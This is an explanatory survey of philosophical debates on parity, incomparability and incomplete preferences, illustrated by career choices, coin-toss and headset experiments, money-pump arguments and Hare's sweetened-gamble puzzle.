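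Elson accepts for the sake of argument that Michelangelo is not a borderline case, but lesser sculptors could be. Michelangelo may be definitely incomparable with Mozart and Talentlessi definitely worse, while it is vague whether some mediocre sculptors in between are worse than Mozart or incomparable with him. No single step down the line of sculptors would then seem to make the difference, just as no single pound seems to make anyone rich. Chang's last reply doesn't cover the mediocre sculptors, because it is not definite that all three familiar relations fail for them.

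Her opponent could instead say that the boundary is sharp. The argument would then not be a sorites, but its fourth statement would deny what the opponent believes. That statement would need its own defence, which would make the rest of the chain unnecessary. Elson admits that he has not shown that parity doesn't exist, or even that the argument is definitely a sorites. We know that the argument about money is wrong because we know that millionaires are rich, but we can't start by assuming that Mozart and Michelangelo are incomparable.

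Henrik Andersson likewise argues in *Parity and Comparability* (2016) that the principle may beg the question. He adds that it leaves very little room for incomparability, since almost any option is comparable with a bad enough version of the other. Chang's restriction to respects that we can balance partly answers the second complaint, but it makes the first harder to answer. To know that the principle applies to accounting and skydiving, we would have to know that security and excitement can be balanced across the whole line, and someone who thinks the careers incomparable will doubt that. Chang similarly accuses some of her critics of assuming that one of the three familiar relations must hold in a hard case.

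Believers in parity must also accept that a small step makes a difference somewhere, because at some point between Talentlessi and Michelangelo, the sculptors stop being worse than Mozart and start being on a par with him. Chang can say that changing from one kind of comparison to another is less drastic than changing from some comparison to none. But if the boundary between "worse" and "on a par" can be vague, her opponent can reasonably ask why the boundary between "worse" and "incomparable" can't be vague too.

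### Distances and intervals

Even if the chaining argument works, it shows only that there is some fourth relation. To explain this relation, Chang compared differences in value with distances. London and Glasgow are 345 miles apart by air, and the distance doesn't favour either city. Similarly, two careers on a par would differ in value, but the difference wouldn't favour either career.

Carlson (2007), in *Parity Defined in Terms of Betterness*, thinks the comparison with distance fails. One career can be better than another, just as one parcel can be heavier than another, but one city can't be "distancier" than another, because distance is a relation between two cities. If each career has an amount of value, the one with more is better. If the careers don't differ in amount of value, Carlson wonders how parity differs from incomparability.

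Joshua Gert proposed giving each option a range of values instead of a single number, and counting one option as better than another only if the bottom of its range is above the top of the other's. Suppose accounting has the range 5 to 8 and skydiving 4 to 9. The ranges overlap, so neither career is better. Now suppose the skydiver's pay rises slightly. The new skydiving career is better than the old one only if its range starts above 9, but then it is also better than accounting. A small improvement to skydiving would therefore always decide the choice, which is what parity was supposed to prevent.

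In *Parity, Interval Value, and Choice*, Chang (2005) asked whether a different rule for comparing ranges could succeed. She assumed, among other things, that "better than" is transitive, that only identical ranges are equally good, and that either of two options on a par can improve slightly without becoming better than the other. The first stage of her proof leaves forty-six rules, and the last leaves only one. Under this rule, an option is better if its range is at least as high at both ends and higher at one. Two options are on a par if one range extends beyond the other at both ends. If a pay rise moves skydiving from 4–9 to 4.5–9.5, skydiving is better than it was but still on a par with accounting.

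Chang rejects this rule too, with an example about fruit juice. Suppose apple, orange and pineapple juice are on a par for taste. A blend of any two might taste better than either of those juices alone without tasting better than the third. But under the rule, three ranges that are on a par are nested one inside another. If a blend is better than both the widest and the narrowest, the top of its range must be at least as high as the widest's top and the bottom at least as high as the narrowest's bottom, so it is also better than the juice in the middle. If the example describes a real possibility, no interval model that meets her assumptions can represent parity. The example works just as well if the juices are incomparable, so intervals would fail for incomparable options too.

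### What someone may prefer

*Value Relations* (Rabinowicz 2008) keeps one part of Gert's approach, explaining value relations by which preferences are rationally permissible. One career is better than another if anyone familiar with both is required to prefer it. They are equally good if indifference is required. Accounting and skydiving are on a par if it is permissible to prefer either one to the other. Two well-informed people could then have opposite preferences without either being mistaken.

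Rabinowicz also allows for someone who neither prefers one option nor is indifferent. Such a person sees reasons on both sides and can't balance them, and if forced to choose will do so without resolving the conflict. Two options are incomparable if this is the only permissible attitude. With preference for either option and indifference, that makes four possible attitudes, each permissible or not. At least one must be permissible, so there are 2⁴ − 1 = 15 possible relations.

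| Permissible attitudes | Relation between the careers |
|---|---|
| Only preferring accounting | Accounting is better |
| Only preferring skydiving | Skydiving is better |
| Only indifference | Equally good |
| Only having no preference and not being indifferent | Incomparable |
| Both preferences, with or without either of the other attitudes | On a par (four relations) |
| Any other combination | Seven further relations |

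One of the seven further relations holds when it is permissible to prefer accounting or to be indifferent, but not to prefer skydiving. So if Rabinowicz is right, parity is not the only relation to add to "better than", "worse than" and "equally good".

The model uses whole rankings instead of ranges, and one option is better than another when it is higher in every permissible ranking. Suppose that for the woman with the posting, each weight for friendship from 1 to 1.5 gives a permissible ranking. Some of these rankings put the posting first and others put the job near home first, so the two are on a par, and they stay on a par if the posting improves slightly. The model can also handle the juices, since people may differ over which juice to rank first, and someone who loves pineapple may rank it above a blend of apple and orange.

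Many of the options Raz called incomparable would then be on a par. Rabinowicz isn't sure that options of the same general kind are ever strictly incomparable. His best candidate is *Sophie's Choice*, in which a mother has to choose which of her children to save. Perhaps she is not permitted to prefer one child or to be indifferent, but he asks whether rationality or morality forbids these attitudes. Neither attitude is forbidden to someone torn between accounting and skydiving. If such options are on a par, part of the disagreement between Chang and Raz may be about how to use the word "incomparable".

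Chang does not accept the model as an account of what parity is, because she thinks that how two careers compare and how to respond to them are separate questions. Her objection matters if a career's value explains why we should prefer it. In that case, it would be permissible to prefer either career because they are on a par, so that permissibility could not be what parity consists in.

### Defining parity by "better than"

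Carlson's own definition of parity uses only the relation "better than", not preferences. Option A is "almost better than" option B if A isn't better than B, but either everything better than A is also better than B, or everything worse than B is also worse than A. A and B are on a par if neither is better than the other and there is a third option, C, that meets one of two conditions. Either C is better than one of them and almost better than the other, or one of them is better than C and the other is almost better than C.

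The posting illustrates this if we again count one option as better when it scores higher at every weight from 1 to 1.5. If the posting's achievement score rises from 9 to 10, it ties with the job near home when friendship has a weight of 1.5 and scores higher at every other weight, so it is not better than the job. But anything better than this improved posting is also better than the job, so the improved posting is almost better than the job. It is also better than the original posting. The original posting and the job are therefore on a par.

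Carlson does not claim that parity exists. He relies on a strengthened version of the chaining argument to show that options which fit his definition are comparable, so someone persuaded by Elson could accept the definition but call the relation incomparability. Rabinowicz also points out that the definition can disagree with his own. If only three things existed, and the only fact about their value was that the third was better than the first, Carlson's definition would put the first and second on a par, even if it were irrational to prefer either one to the other. Such a small domain is less worrying because Carlson applies his definition to all possible bearers of a kind of value.

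*On the Possibility of Parity* (2026) represents each option as a vector, a list of numbers with one for each dimension of value. The posting's vector is (9, 3, 5) and the job's is (4, 7, 5). On this view, two options are on a par when each is better than the other in some respect, which is possible only if there is more than one dimension.

A vector keeps the information that a single score discards, but this test for parity counts too many options as on a par. It would also put a posting that scored 100 for achievement and 6.9 for friendship on a par with the job, although almost anyone would call the posting better. To exclude such cases, we need to know how much of one good can outweigh a loss of another, and the vectors don't contain that information.

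### Choosing between careers on a par

Parity matters most to a chooser who accepts Chang's assumption that a choice can be justified only if the options are comparable. On that assumption, a choice between accounting and skydiving can't be justified if they are incomparable, but either is permissible if they are on a par. Earlier writers saw less of a difference. According to Chang, Parfit thought that we should treat imprecisely equal options as we treat incomparable ones, and Griffin thought that we should treat roughly equal options as if they were equally good.

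Chang argues that parity differs from both because the permission depends on a person's other choices. Suppose someone turns down a well-paid accounting job to become a skydiver, and later has the chance to swap skydiving for the same accounting job at lower pay. In each choice, considered alone, the two careers are on a par. But accepting the second offer would leave her with a worse job than one she could have had, so Chang thinks her first choice rules out accepting it. If all the careers were equally good, she could switch as often as she liked without losing anything.

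This distinguishes parity from equality more clearly than from incomparability. Chang concedes that incomparable options can lead to the same loss, but she says that with them there was no rational answer in the first place. Someone who thinks the careers incomparable could still adopt a rule against ending up with a worse job than one she has turned down, and would then make the same choices.

Parity and incomparability differ more clearly in practice when there is a third option. Carlson takes parity to require that two options be fairly similar in value, so anything much better than one of them is also better than the other. Suppose the woman choosing between accounting and skydiving learns that a career in medicine would be much better for her than accounting. If accounting and skydiving are on a par, medicine is also better than skydiving, and she doesn't need to compare medicine and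 skydiving directly. She may still have to compare them if accounting and skydiving are incomparable, because medicine might then not be better than skydiving.

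## Tossing a coin over a major decision: choosing without a complete ranking

Someone who can't rank two careers still has to choose one. In *Heads or Tails*, the economist Steven Levitt (2020) reports what happened when he offered to settle decisions like this with a coin toss.

### Twenty-two thousand tosses

In January 2013, Levitt opened a website for people who were struggling to make a decision. He recruited them mostly through his *Freakonomics* blog and podcast, and partly through reddit and the press. Visitors picked a question from a list or wrote their own, rated their happiness, estimated how likely they were to make the change they were considering, and tossed a virtual coin. Heads usually meant making the change, and tails meant not making it for at least two months.

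About 165,000 people visited the site in a year, and they made 22,511 usable tosses. The most popular major questions were whether to quit a job (2,186 tosses), break up with a partner (1,686) and go back to school (1,203). Outside raters judged how much each question mattered, and Levitt classed these three and seven others as "important". The remaining questions included whether to go on a diet or get a tattoo. He surveyed people again after two months and six months. About 30 per cent had named a friend or relative, whom he also surveyed.

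After two months, 63 per cent of those who replied had made the choice that matched their coin toss, compared with the 50 per cent expected by chance. On important questions the figure was 56 per cent, which means that heads made people about 11 percentage points more likely to make an important change.

Six months after the toss, people who had made an important change were about one point happier, on a ten-point scale, than people who hadn't. That proves little, because people who change jobs or partners differ in many ways from people who don't. Levitt therefore compared everyone who got heads with everyone who got tails, since only chance separated the two groups. On important questions, his figures imply that the heads group was about a quarter of a point happier after six months. The toss had altered the decisions of only about one person in nine, so he credits the whole gap to them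 and divides:

*0.24 ÷ 0.112 ≈ 2.15 points*

The standard error is 0.65, so chance is an unlikely explanation. After two months the estimate was only 0.55, and the true effect could easily have been zero. Less important changes had no detectable effect at either time. Estimates for single questions are very rough. The estimate for quitting a job is 5.2 points, but anything from under one point to nearly ten would fit the data.

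### What the undecided were undecided about

Levitt takes this as evidence that people are too cautious about big changes. On standard economic theory, people who are wavering between two options should do equally well, on average, with either. But the people who made a change because of the coin toss did better. If Levitt is right, many of them had options that could be ranked all along, and they had stayed put even though leaving was better.

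The people who used the site may be poor examples of Raz's choice between law and music, because they came for different reasons. Some may have known that they ought to go and lacked the nerve, while others may have lacked information or thought the options equally good. Levitt's questions don't separate these people from anyone who faced a real gap in the ranking. *Heads or Tails* (2016), the working-paper version, does divide the results for important questions by how sure people were beforehand about whether they would change. For the uncertain, the six-month effect was 1.85 points with a standard error of 1.12, which is compatible with no effect. For people who already leaned one way, it was 2.66 with a standard error of 0.80. The difference between the groups is well within chance, so we can't conclude that the change helped only people who had half decided, but the evidence is weaker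 for the uncertain, who matter most here.

Obeying the coin doesn't show what someone thought of the options. Levitt suggests that a wish to help science, or to please him, could have swayed people who were on the margin. A small inducement like that would break a tie between equally good options. It wouldn't make one of two unrankable options better than the other, but a person might still welcome it as a way to settle the matter.

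The participants were mostly young, male and highly educated, and they were willing to consult a coin about their marriages, so their rate of compliance is probably a poor guide to how other people would behave. The six-month happiness estimate for important questions uses 2,874 responses from about 8,000 tosses, partly because the study ended before some surveys were due. People who had followed the coin were also somewhat more likely to reply. The friends and relatives confirmed that people who made changes were happier, but there were too few of them to check the estimate that relies on the coin. That estimate also assumes that the toss affected people's happiness only through what they did, but someone who hoped for heads, got tails and stayed in her job might be gloomier because of the toss itself.

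A more basic limit is that happiness is only one of the goods at stake. Someone who leaves a demanding job may become happier and achieve less. In the example of the posting abroad and the job near home, both options bring 5 units of pleasure, so measuring only pleasure would produce a tie and leave out everything the woman is torn about. Even if Levitt's two points are exactly right, we can't infer from them whether these people's lives went better overall, or whether that question always has an answer.

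### Letting people decline to choose

In a laboratory, researchers can at least give people the option of not choosing. In *Choice, deferral, and consistency* (2022), Costa-Gomes, Cueva and colleagues showed people at the University of St Andrews all 26 possible menus of two or more items from a set of five headsets. The headsets cost about the same but were hard to compare. For instance, the only wireless one came from the least familiar brand. One group had to choose from every menu, while the other could answer "I'm not choosing now".

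One participant in four won a headset from a randomly selected menu. Winners who had put off choosing from that menu chose at the end and paid £1 in the first experiment, or 50p in the second. Winners who had chosen a headset and then changed their minds paid more, £4 or £6. Anyone with a clear favourite therefore had a reason to name it immediately.

Of the 154 people who were free to defer, 35 per cent did so at least once, and the group as a whole deferred on about one menu in six. In the choices they did make, 71 per cent of this group never contradicted themselves, compared with 57 per cent of the people who had to choose. A person contradicted themselves if, for example, they took headset A when B was available and later took B when A was available.

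Part of that difference arises because people who make fewer choices have fewer chances to contradict themselves. When Costa-Gomes and colleagues subtracted the share of random choosers who would have passed the same test, the gap fell from 14 percentage points to about 4. Their comparison by personality is more persuasive. Among the third of people who scored as most indecisive on a questionnaire, 78 per cent were consistent when they could defer and only 47 per cent when they couldn't. Among the most decisive third, the figures were 72 and 70 per cent. Making people choose seems to produce inconsistency mainly in those who find choosing hard.

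Deferring doesn't prove that someone's ranking has a gap, though. The economist Amartya Sen distinguished "tentative" incompleteness, which comes from limited information, from "assertive" incompleteness, which comes from an unresolved conflict of values. In the first experiment, people could try the headsets on before their final choice, so some may have deferred in order to learn more. In the second they could not, yet they deferred about as often. Some people may also just tend to put off decisions. In the first experiment, 58 people deferred even when the menu had only one headset, and the researchers left them out of the main analysis because their other deferrals were hard to interpret.

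Nielsen and Rigotti (2022), in *Revealed Incomplete Preferences*, used gambles for money. They estimated each person's preferences from their choices and paid people according to those estimates rather than the choices themselves. Thirty-nine per cent expressed incomplete preferences. The share was about the same when people knew the odds, so Nielsen and Rigotti attribute most of the incompleteness to imprecise tastes. Incompleteness of this sort is closer to Sen's assertive kind.

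Experiments that let people choose several items from the same menu can distinguish indifference from an incomplete ranking. *On the Elicitation of Weak Preferences* (Gerasimou, 2021) gave 138 people this option and found that most were indifferent between at least some goods. If people may only choose one item or decline, they might decline because of a tie, which is easily confused with being unable to rank the items.

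In both studies of incompleteness, a substantial minority of participants left some options unranked. Choosing between headsets or small gambles involves much less conflict between values than choosing between friendship and achievement, so gaps in people's rankings may well be more common in career choices, though nobody can test this by running the same experiment with careers as the prizes.

### A range of weights

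Weights are admissible if a person or theory regards them as reasonable. If one option counts as better than another only when it scores higher at every admissible weight, the ranking is incomplete. It is still transitive, because if A beats B at every weight and B beats C at every weight, then A also beats C at every weight.

The woman's posting has 5 more units of achievement than the job near home and 4 fewer of friendship. If achievement has a weight of 1 and friendship a weight of *w*, the posting leads by

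*5 − 4w*

The lead falls to zero at a weight of 1.25, so a range from 1 to 1.5 leaves the two jobs unranked. They aren't equally good, because they tie at only one weight in the range.

Now suppose the posting's achievement score rises from 9 to 9.2. Its lead becomes 5.2 − 4*w*, and the tie moves to 1.3.

| | Friendship weight 1 | Weight 1.25 | Weight 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posting abroad | 17 | 17.75 | 18.5 |
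| Improved posting | 17.2 | 17.95 | 18.7 |
| Job near home | 16 | 17.75 | 19.5 |

The improved posting is better than the original in every column but still worse than the job near home in the last column, which is the pattern in the small-improvement argument.

The arithmetic doesn't explain why there is a range of weights, and the reason can affect what the woman should do. If she thinks that one weight is correct but doesn't know which, she can treat her choice as a gamble. Suppose she thinks every weight from 1 to 1.5 is equally likely, though few people's confidence is spread so exactly. The average is then 1.25, the original options have the same expected score, and the improvement to 9.2 should decide the matter. But if all the weights are admissible because nothing singles one out, the improvement doesn't make the posting better than the job.

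The result can also depend on exactly where the range ends. If friendship's weight ranges from 1 to 1.24, the posting is better, but extending the range to 1.26 leaves the options unranked. A person who can't say whether friendship counts for 1.2 or 1.3 is unlikely to be sure where the reasonable weights stop. Using a range avoids false precision about one number but requires some precision about two. It does help when an option wins comfortably, because the exact ends then make no difference.

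### Optimal and maximal options

An option is optimal if it is at least as good as every alternative. Neither of the woman's jobs is optimal, so a rule that permits only optimal options would forbid her to take either. Sen proposed a weaker rule. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it permits any option that is maximal, meaning that no alternative is better. Both jobs are maximal, so the rule permits her to take either one.

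The maximal rule also deals with Buridan's ass, which in the old story starves between two haystacks because it has no reason to prefer either. Each haystack is maximal even if the ass can't rank them, but starving isn't, because both haystacks are better.

The rule still excludes some options. Suppose a second job near home is slightly duller, with 3.8 units of achievement, but otherwise the same as the first. It is not worse than the posting, because it scores higher when friendship has a weight of 1.5. But the first job near home scores higher than the second at every weight, so the second isn't maximal.

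A third kind of offer causes more trouble. Suppose a job in a city two hours away provides 6 units of achievement, 5.2 of friendship and 5 of pleasure. It scores 16.2, 17.5 and 18.8 at the three weights in the table. It beats the job near home at a weight of 1 and the original posting at 1.5, so neither is better than it, and it is maximal. Yet at every weight in the range, one of the other two scores higher. The woman could therefore take the city job without choosing anything worse than an available alternative, even though it never comes first. She might reasonably adopt a stricter rule and consider only options that come first at some admissible weight. Someone who likes compromises will object that this rule excludes the middle course, but if balance is what makes that course attractive, the scores should have included it.

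Chang can accept the maximal rule for jobs that are on a par but not for incomparable ones, because she thinks a choice can be justified only between comparable options. Raz replies that there are good reasons for each option, and that these justify choosing it whether or not they defeat the reasons for the other. Raz seems right. A woman who says she took the posting for the work it let her do has justified her choice, and it would be odd to deny this because the posting and the job near home turned out to be incomparable rather than on a par.

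### Good enough

Another way to act without a complete ranking is to satisfice, which means accepting an option that is good enough. Herbert Simon, the economist and psychologist who introduced the term in the 1950s, was interested in people with limited time and information. Looking for the best possible job could take years, so setting a standard and stopping when an offer meets it is a sensible way to pursue a good outcome overall. This kind of satisficing doesn't involve knowingly turning down anything better.

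The philosopher Michael Slote defended a more radical version in 1989. He argued that a person can be justified in taking what is good enough even when the search is over and something better is available. He also thought that being content with a moderate amount of a good may be an admirable trait.

Suppose the woman counts a life as good enough if it scores at least 15 at every admissible weight. The duller job near home passes, since its lowest score is 15.8. Slote's view would then permit her to take it even when the better job is also available, with the same hours and the same friends nearby. The usual objection is that she would be choosing a worse option for no reason. Slote can answer that her reason is moderation. But if moderation is worth something, it may make the duller job the better choice, and then she isn't settling for less. If it is worth nothing, it is hard to see how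 it justifies the loss.

Satisficing of this kind adds little that the woman needs. If both of her original options are good enough, she may take either, but the maximal rule already allowed that. She gains only permission to take options that are worse at every weight.

### Picking and committing

The maximal rule doesn't settle which of the two jobs she should take. She could pick arbitrarily, as a shopper takes one of many identical tins from a shelf, and tossing a coin is one way to do that. The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson thinks it sometimes makes sense to leave room for whims and moods, as when deciding what to do on a leisurely Sunday afternoon. This is harder to accept for a career, because many people want their major choices to reflect who they are.

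Quite a few people choose to hand decisions over. In *Revealed preferences under uncertainty*, Cettolin and Riedl (2019) let people choose between a gamble with known odds and one with unknown odds, or leave the choice to a random device. According to Costa-Gomes and colleagues' summary, half the participants used the device more than once. In a further experiment, half of these repeat users would never pay a small amount for it, and about a third always would. Those who never paid behaved as we'd expect if people use the device because they can't rank the gambles. Those who always paid seem to want the randomness itself. One motive, Levitt suggests, is that people may feel less regret about a decision they didn't control.

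Chang thinks people can do better than pick arbitrarily. She distinguishes given reasons, which come from the facts about the options, from will-based reasons, which people create by committing themselves. When the given reasons leave two careers on a par, the woman can commit to the posting and so give herself a new reason to take it. Tossing a coin doesn't create such a reason, though she could toss it first and then commit to the result.

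One difficulty is that she could just as well have committed to the job near home. Her given reasons didn't determine which reason she should create, so she seems to have merely picked a commitment where she would otherwise have picked a job. Chang can accept this and say that the commitment matters afterwards, because it gives her an added reason to stay in the posting that she would lack if she had merely picked it.

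One of Levitt's findings may fit her view, but it has another possible explanation. After two months, people who had made an important change because of the coin were much more likely to believe that they had decided correctly, although there was no clear sign yet that they were happier. Perhaps they had committed to the new job or the single life and so acquired reasons that they didn't have before. But they may only have been justifying the change to themselves, and Levitt says he regrets not asking their friends about the decision. People who obeyed the coin by staying where they were could also have committed themselves, and it isn't obvious why changing would encourage more commitment than staying.

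## Switching careers step by step: repeated choices, cycles and risk

The maximal rule lets the woman take either the posting abroad or the job near home, because neither is better. The rule looks less safe when she has to apply it more than once. Suppose she has the job near home (achievement 4, friendship 7, pleasure 5) and leaves it for the posting (9, 3, 5). Later her old employer offers the job again with longer hours, which would lower friendship to 6.8. If *w* is the weight of friendship, the posting leads by

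*5 − 3.8w*

That is a lead of 1.2 when the weight is 1 and a deficit of 0.7 when it is 1.5. If every weight in that range is admissible, neither option is better, so she may go back. If she does, she will have made two permitted moves and ended up in a worse version of the job she started with.

She could then get an offer of a slightly worse posting, and so on. If each new offer has 0.2 units less of its main good than the last offer of the same kind, she can keep moving until friendship in the job near home has fallen from 7 to 5.4. The next version of that job, at 5.2, is the first to score lower than her current posting at every weight.

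The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a similar sequence using Raz's example of careers in law and music. After a few switches, it adds, someone offers to sell the person her original career for a small fee. That career is better than her current one, so she pays. She is now back where she began with less money, and the sequence can start again. This is a money pump, a series of trades that each look acceptable but together leave a person paying for something she could have kept for nothing.

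The pump can't reliably make money from her, because she is never required to make the downward moves. But she could lose a lot without making a mistake at any single step, and many philosophers think something must have gone wrong.

### Reasons to stay put

Careers are unusually ill-suited to repeated switching because, according to the encyclopedia, a career tends to succeed only if the person sticks with it. Someone who moves constantly gets little of what made either option attractive. Nien-hê Hsieh argued in 2007 that success may also require a favourable attitude to the considerations that support one career over others. After a year abroad, the woman may care more about her work there, and the attractions of the job near home may count for less. Ruth Chang holds that people can create new reasons by committing themselves, which would have a similar effect.

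These replies work only if the change in her is large enough. A small pay rise doesn't settle the choice between law and music, and a small added reason to stay abroad wouldn't settle this one. On the numbers above, commitment would have to add more than 0.7 points to the posting to make it better at every weight. The replies also depend on her having had time to change, which she wouldn't have had if the posting and the worse job near home came up on the same afternoon.

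John Broome doubts that choosing always creates value in this way. He suggests that when she chose the posting over the original job, she also chose it over every worse version of that job, so she has already made the choice that the later offer presents. She may still change her mind, provided she repudiates her first decision. Broome is puzzled by someone who endorses both decisions at once, but he doesn't think it is always irrational to end up worse off than you could have been.

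She never thought the posting was better, so it isn't obvious what she has to repudiate, though the range of weights suggests an answer. Leaving for the posting makes sense if friendship's weight is below 1.25, and returning to the worse job makes sense if it is above about 1.32, so no single weight supports both moves. If she endorses both, she is relying on two reasonable but incompatible views of how much friendship matters.

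### The rule about options already turned down

A rule against taking any option worse than one already turned down would stop the slide. At the start, the woman could still choose either the original job near home or the posting. If she gave up the original job, she would then have to refuse the worse version of it. The rule does not give her a complete ranking with the posting above the worse job, because her refusal depends on her history. If she had never held the original job, she could have accepted the worse one.

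In *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022), the philosopher Johan Gustafsson objects that this rule gives weight to a sunk cost. When the second offer arrives, the original job is no longer available, and he thinks it shouldn't matter that she could once have had it. In his view, only her preferences between the options still open to her should count, and these give her no reason to turn down the worse job.

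Gustafsson agrees that the two moves together are irrational, but he blames the earlier one. She would regret leaving the original job, since that was when she gave up something she prefers to what she now has. If she knew which offers were coming, she should have stayed, because leaving could end in a worse version of that job and could not lead to anything she preferred to it. He adds that leaving would have been irrational even if she had then stayed in the posting, because whether a choice is rational can't depend on what the person actually does later.

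This means she can't rationally accept the posting if she expects to hear later about an inferior job, even though she could decline that job and the posting is no worse than the job near home.

Wlodek Rabinowicz has suggested that a sequence of choices can be irrational even if none of the choices is. Each move might be right on one of the rankings a person is torn between, while the result is worse on all of them, as it is for the woman. Gustafsson replies that such a requirement could never guide anyone, because people make choices one at a time. If it ruled out completing the sequence, her last choice would be irrational after all. Defenders of the rule about past options believe that her last choice is irrational, so much depends on whether caring about what you gave up is a sunk-cost fallacy.

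### Paying to keep a job

Caution about the first move protects her from the simple pump, but Gustafsson has designed another that exploits this caution. Suppose the woman has the job near home and knows she will face the choices below. If she declines everything, she keeps the job and pays nothing.

| Offer | If she accepts | If she declines |
|---|---|---|
| First | Job near home, less £100 | She gets the second offer |
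| Second | Job near home, less £200 | She gets the third offer |
| Third | Posting abroad | She gets the fourth offer |
| Fourth | Posting abroad, less £100 | Job near home |

We can work out what she should do by starting at the end, assuming that sums this small never decide between the two jobs.

- At the fourth offer, she can't rank the two options and might choose either.
- At the third, declining could therefore leave her with the posting less £100, and could not lead to anything she prefers to the posting. Caution tells her to accept.
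- At the second, declining will therefore get her the posting. She can't rank that against the job near home less £200, so again she might choose either.
- At the first, declining could therefore cost her £200, and could not lead to anything she prefers to keeping her job for £100. Caution tells her to pay.

She pays £100 for a job she could have kept for nothing, and this time the reasoning requires her to do it. Gustafsson concludes that incomplete preferences are irrational.

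An obvious response is that she could plan to decline all four offers and then do so. Gustafsson accepts that his argument would fail if rationality required people to follow a plan unless they preferred to abandon it, but he doesn't think rationality requires this. Her plan excluded taking the posting less £100 presumably because she could have had it at full pay. By the fourth offer she no longer has that option, so she no longer has her reason for sticking to the plan.

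Abandoning the plan may not be irrational, but she only needs to be confident that she will carry it out. Gustafsson answers that his case for caution doesn't depend on what she expects to do, so even certainty would make no difference. But then a woman who knows that she will decline every offer must still pay £100 to protect herself from accepting one. It is easier to believe that one of his premises is false. *There are no coherence theorems*, an essay about whether advanced AI agents must satisfy such axioms, points out more generally that money-pump arguments are not theorems, because they need substantive assumptions that may be wrong.

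Even if the money-pump argument works, it shows only that her preferences should be complete, not that one of the two jobs is better for her. She could make them complete by setting the weight of friendship at 1.2, even though 1.2 is no more accurate than 1.3.

### Two kinds of intransitivity

In this sequence of jobs, as in the small-improvement argument, "not worse than" fails to be transitive, but "better than" does not. The worse job near home is worse than the original job, even though it is not worse than the posting and the posting is not worse than the original job.

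Larry Temkin and Stuart Rachels make the much more radical claim that "better than" itself is not transitive, so one life can be better than a second, and the second better than a third, without the first being better than the third. Their best-known arguments use a spectrum of cases, and we can construct one within a single human life.

A month of agony seems less bad than a pain that is 5 per cent less intense but lasts 8 per cent longer, since the difference in intensity is slight. We can repeat this step, making the pain a little milder and longer each time. After 90 steps, the pain is about 1 per cent as intense as at the start, perhaps a faint itch, and it lasts 85 years. If each step makes things worse and "worse than" is transitive, a lifetime with a faint itch is worse than a month of agony. Many people would say the lifetime with the itch is better. Anyone who accepts both this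 judgement and every step has to give up transitivity.

A person who measures pain by multiplying intensity by duration can accept the conclusion. Each step raises the total by 2.6 per cent, so the itch comes out about ten times as bad as the agony. Anyone who can't believe this but wants to keep transitivity must reject at least one of the steps.

Incommensurability offers a fairly gentle way to do so. Somewhere in the spectrum, the longer pain may be incommensurable with the one before it, which would break the chain of "worse than", so that nothing follows about how its two ends compare. The encyclopedia discusses this reply for populations, with a condition that also applies here. If the milder pain would be worse than the one before it when it lasted 50 per cent longer instead of 8, we could repair the chain by lengthening that step. The two pains must therefore remain unranked however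 long the milder one lasts. Chang admits that this is generally implausible, since if two careers are on a par, enough extra salary would make one of them better, but she thinks it may be true in a spectrum like this. This is still hard to believe of two pains that differ in intensity by 5 per cent, and chains that run from a higher good to a lower one raise the same difficulty.

Vagueness helps to explain why every step looks convincing. It may be certain that some step fails but indeterminate which one, so we find nothing wrong with any particular step. But unless the itch really is worse, every way of making "worse" precise would still leave a 5 per cent drop in intensity that no extra length could make up for.

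Money pumps work better against people who think that "better than" can be circular. *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight* (Gustafsson and Rabinowicz 2020) presents one for people who look ahead. Gustafsson's book includes a pump in which someone prefers law to music, music to teaching, and teaching to law. She is a lawyer, and she knows she will get up to three offers. The first is to pay £100 to remain a lawyer and receive no more offers. If she declines, she can switch to music, and if she declines that too, she can switch to teaching. She would accept the last offer, because she prefers teaching to law. She would therefore accept music to avoid ending up in teaching. So her first choice is between music and law less £100, and she pays as long as £100 matters less to her than the difference between law and music. Every choice follows from a definite preference, so this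 pump doesn't depend on the doubtful appeal to caution.

Temkin and Rachels could reply that their claim is about which lives are better, not about what anyone should prefer. But if a person shouldn't prefer the better of two lives, it is hard to see how knowing which is better would help her choose.

In an earlier paper, *Money Pumps, Incompleteness, and Indeterminacy* (2016), Gustafsson argued that the money-pump argument for transitive preferences fails if preferences may be incomplete, but works if they must be complete and are merely indeterminate. Whether someone choosing between law and the clarinet has a gap in their preferences or only vague ones may therefore affect what they can be required to do over time, even though it seems to make no difference to how the choice feels.

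### Two careers and a coin

So far the woman has known what each option would bring. Caspar Hare showed in "Take the Sugar" (2010) that risk creates a further puzzle. Suppose that careers in law and music can't be ranked, and that an extra £1,000 doesn't change this. Someone must choose between two gambles on the same toss of a fair coin.

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Sweetened gamble | Law and £1,000 | Music and £1,000 |
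| Plain gamble | Music | Law |

Hare thinks she should take the sweetened gamble, because both gambles give her an even chance of each career and the sweetened one also adds £1,000 whatever happens.

But suppose the coin lands heads. The sweetened gamble gives her law and £1,000, the plain one would have given her music, and neither outcome is better. If it lands tails, she gets music and £1,000 instead of law, and again neither is better. She knows before the toss that, however the coin lands, the sweetened gamble won't give her anything better than the plain one would have. It seems to follow that the sweetened gamble isn't better either.

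Tarsney, Lederman and Spears (2024) side with Hare in *Share the Sugar*, citing an argument from Ralf Bader that relies on stochastic dominance, one of the most widely accepted principles for comparing gambles. One gamble stochastically dominates another if, for every possible outcome, it gives at least as high a chance of something at least as good as that outcome, and for some outcome it gives a higher chance. The sweetened gamble stochastically dominates the unsweetened one.

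| Chance of getting something at least as good as… | Sweetened gamble | Plain gamble |
|---|---|---|
| Law | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Music | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Law and £1,000 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Music and £1,000 | 1/2 | 0 |

The argument against the sweetened gamble relies on comparing what the two gambles give when the coin falls the same way. Stochastic dominance depends only on the chance of each outcome. That seems reasonable, because if we swapped heads and tails in the plain gamble, the sweetened one would be better whichever way the coin fell, and it is hard to believe that relabelling a fair coin could matter so much. Several philosophers nevertheless compare the gambles separately for heads and for tails, and reject stochastic dominance in such cases.

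Anyone who explains gaps by a range of weights should agree with Hare. The sweetened gamble has the higher average score whatever weights we use for the goods in law and music, because it adds £1,000 to both careers.

### Gambles with no better outcome

A weaker principle keeps some of the appeal of the argument against Hare: one gamble can be better than another only if at least one of its possible outcomes is better than at least one possible outcome of the other. Lederman (2023) calls this Negative Dominance in *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance*. It doesn't count against taking Hare's sweetened gamble, because that gamble could produce law with £1,000, which is better than law alone, a possible outcome of the plain gamble.

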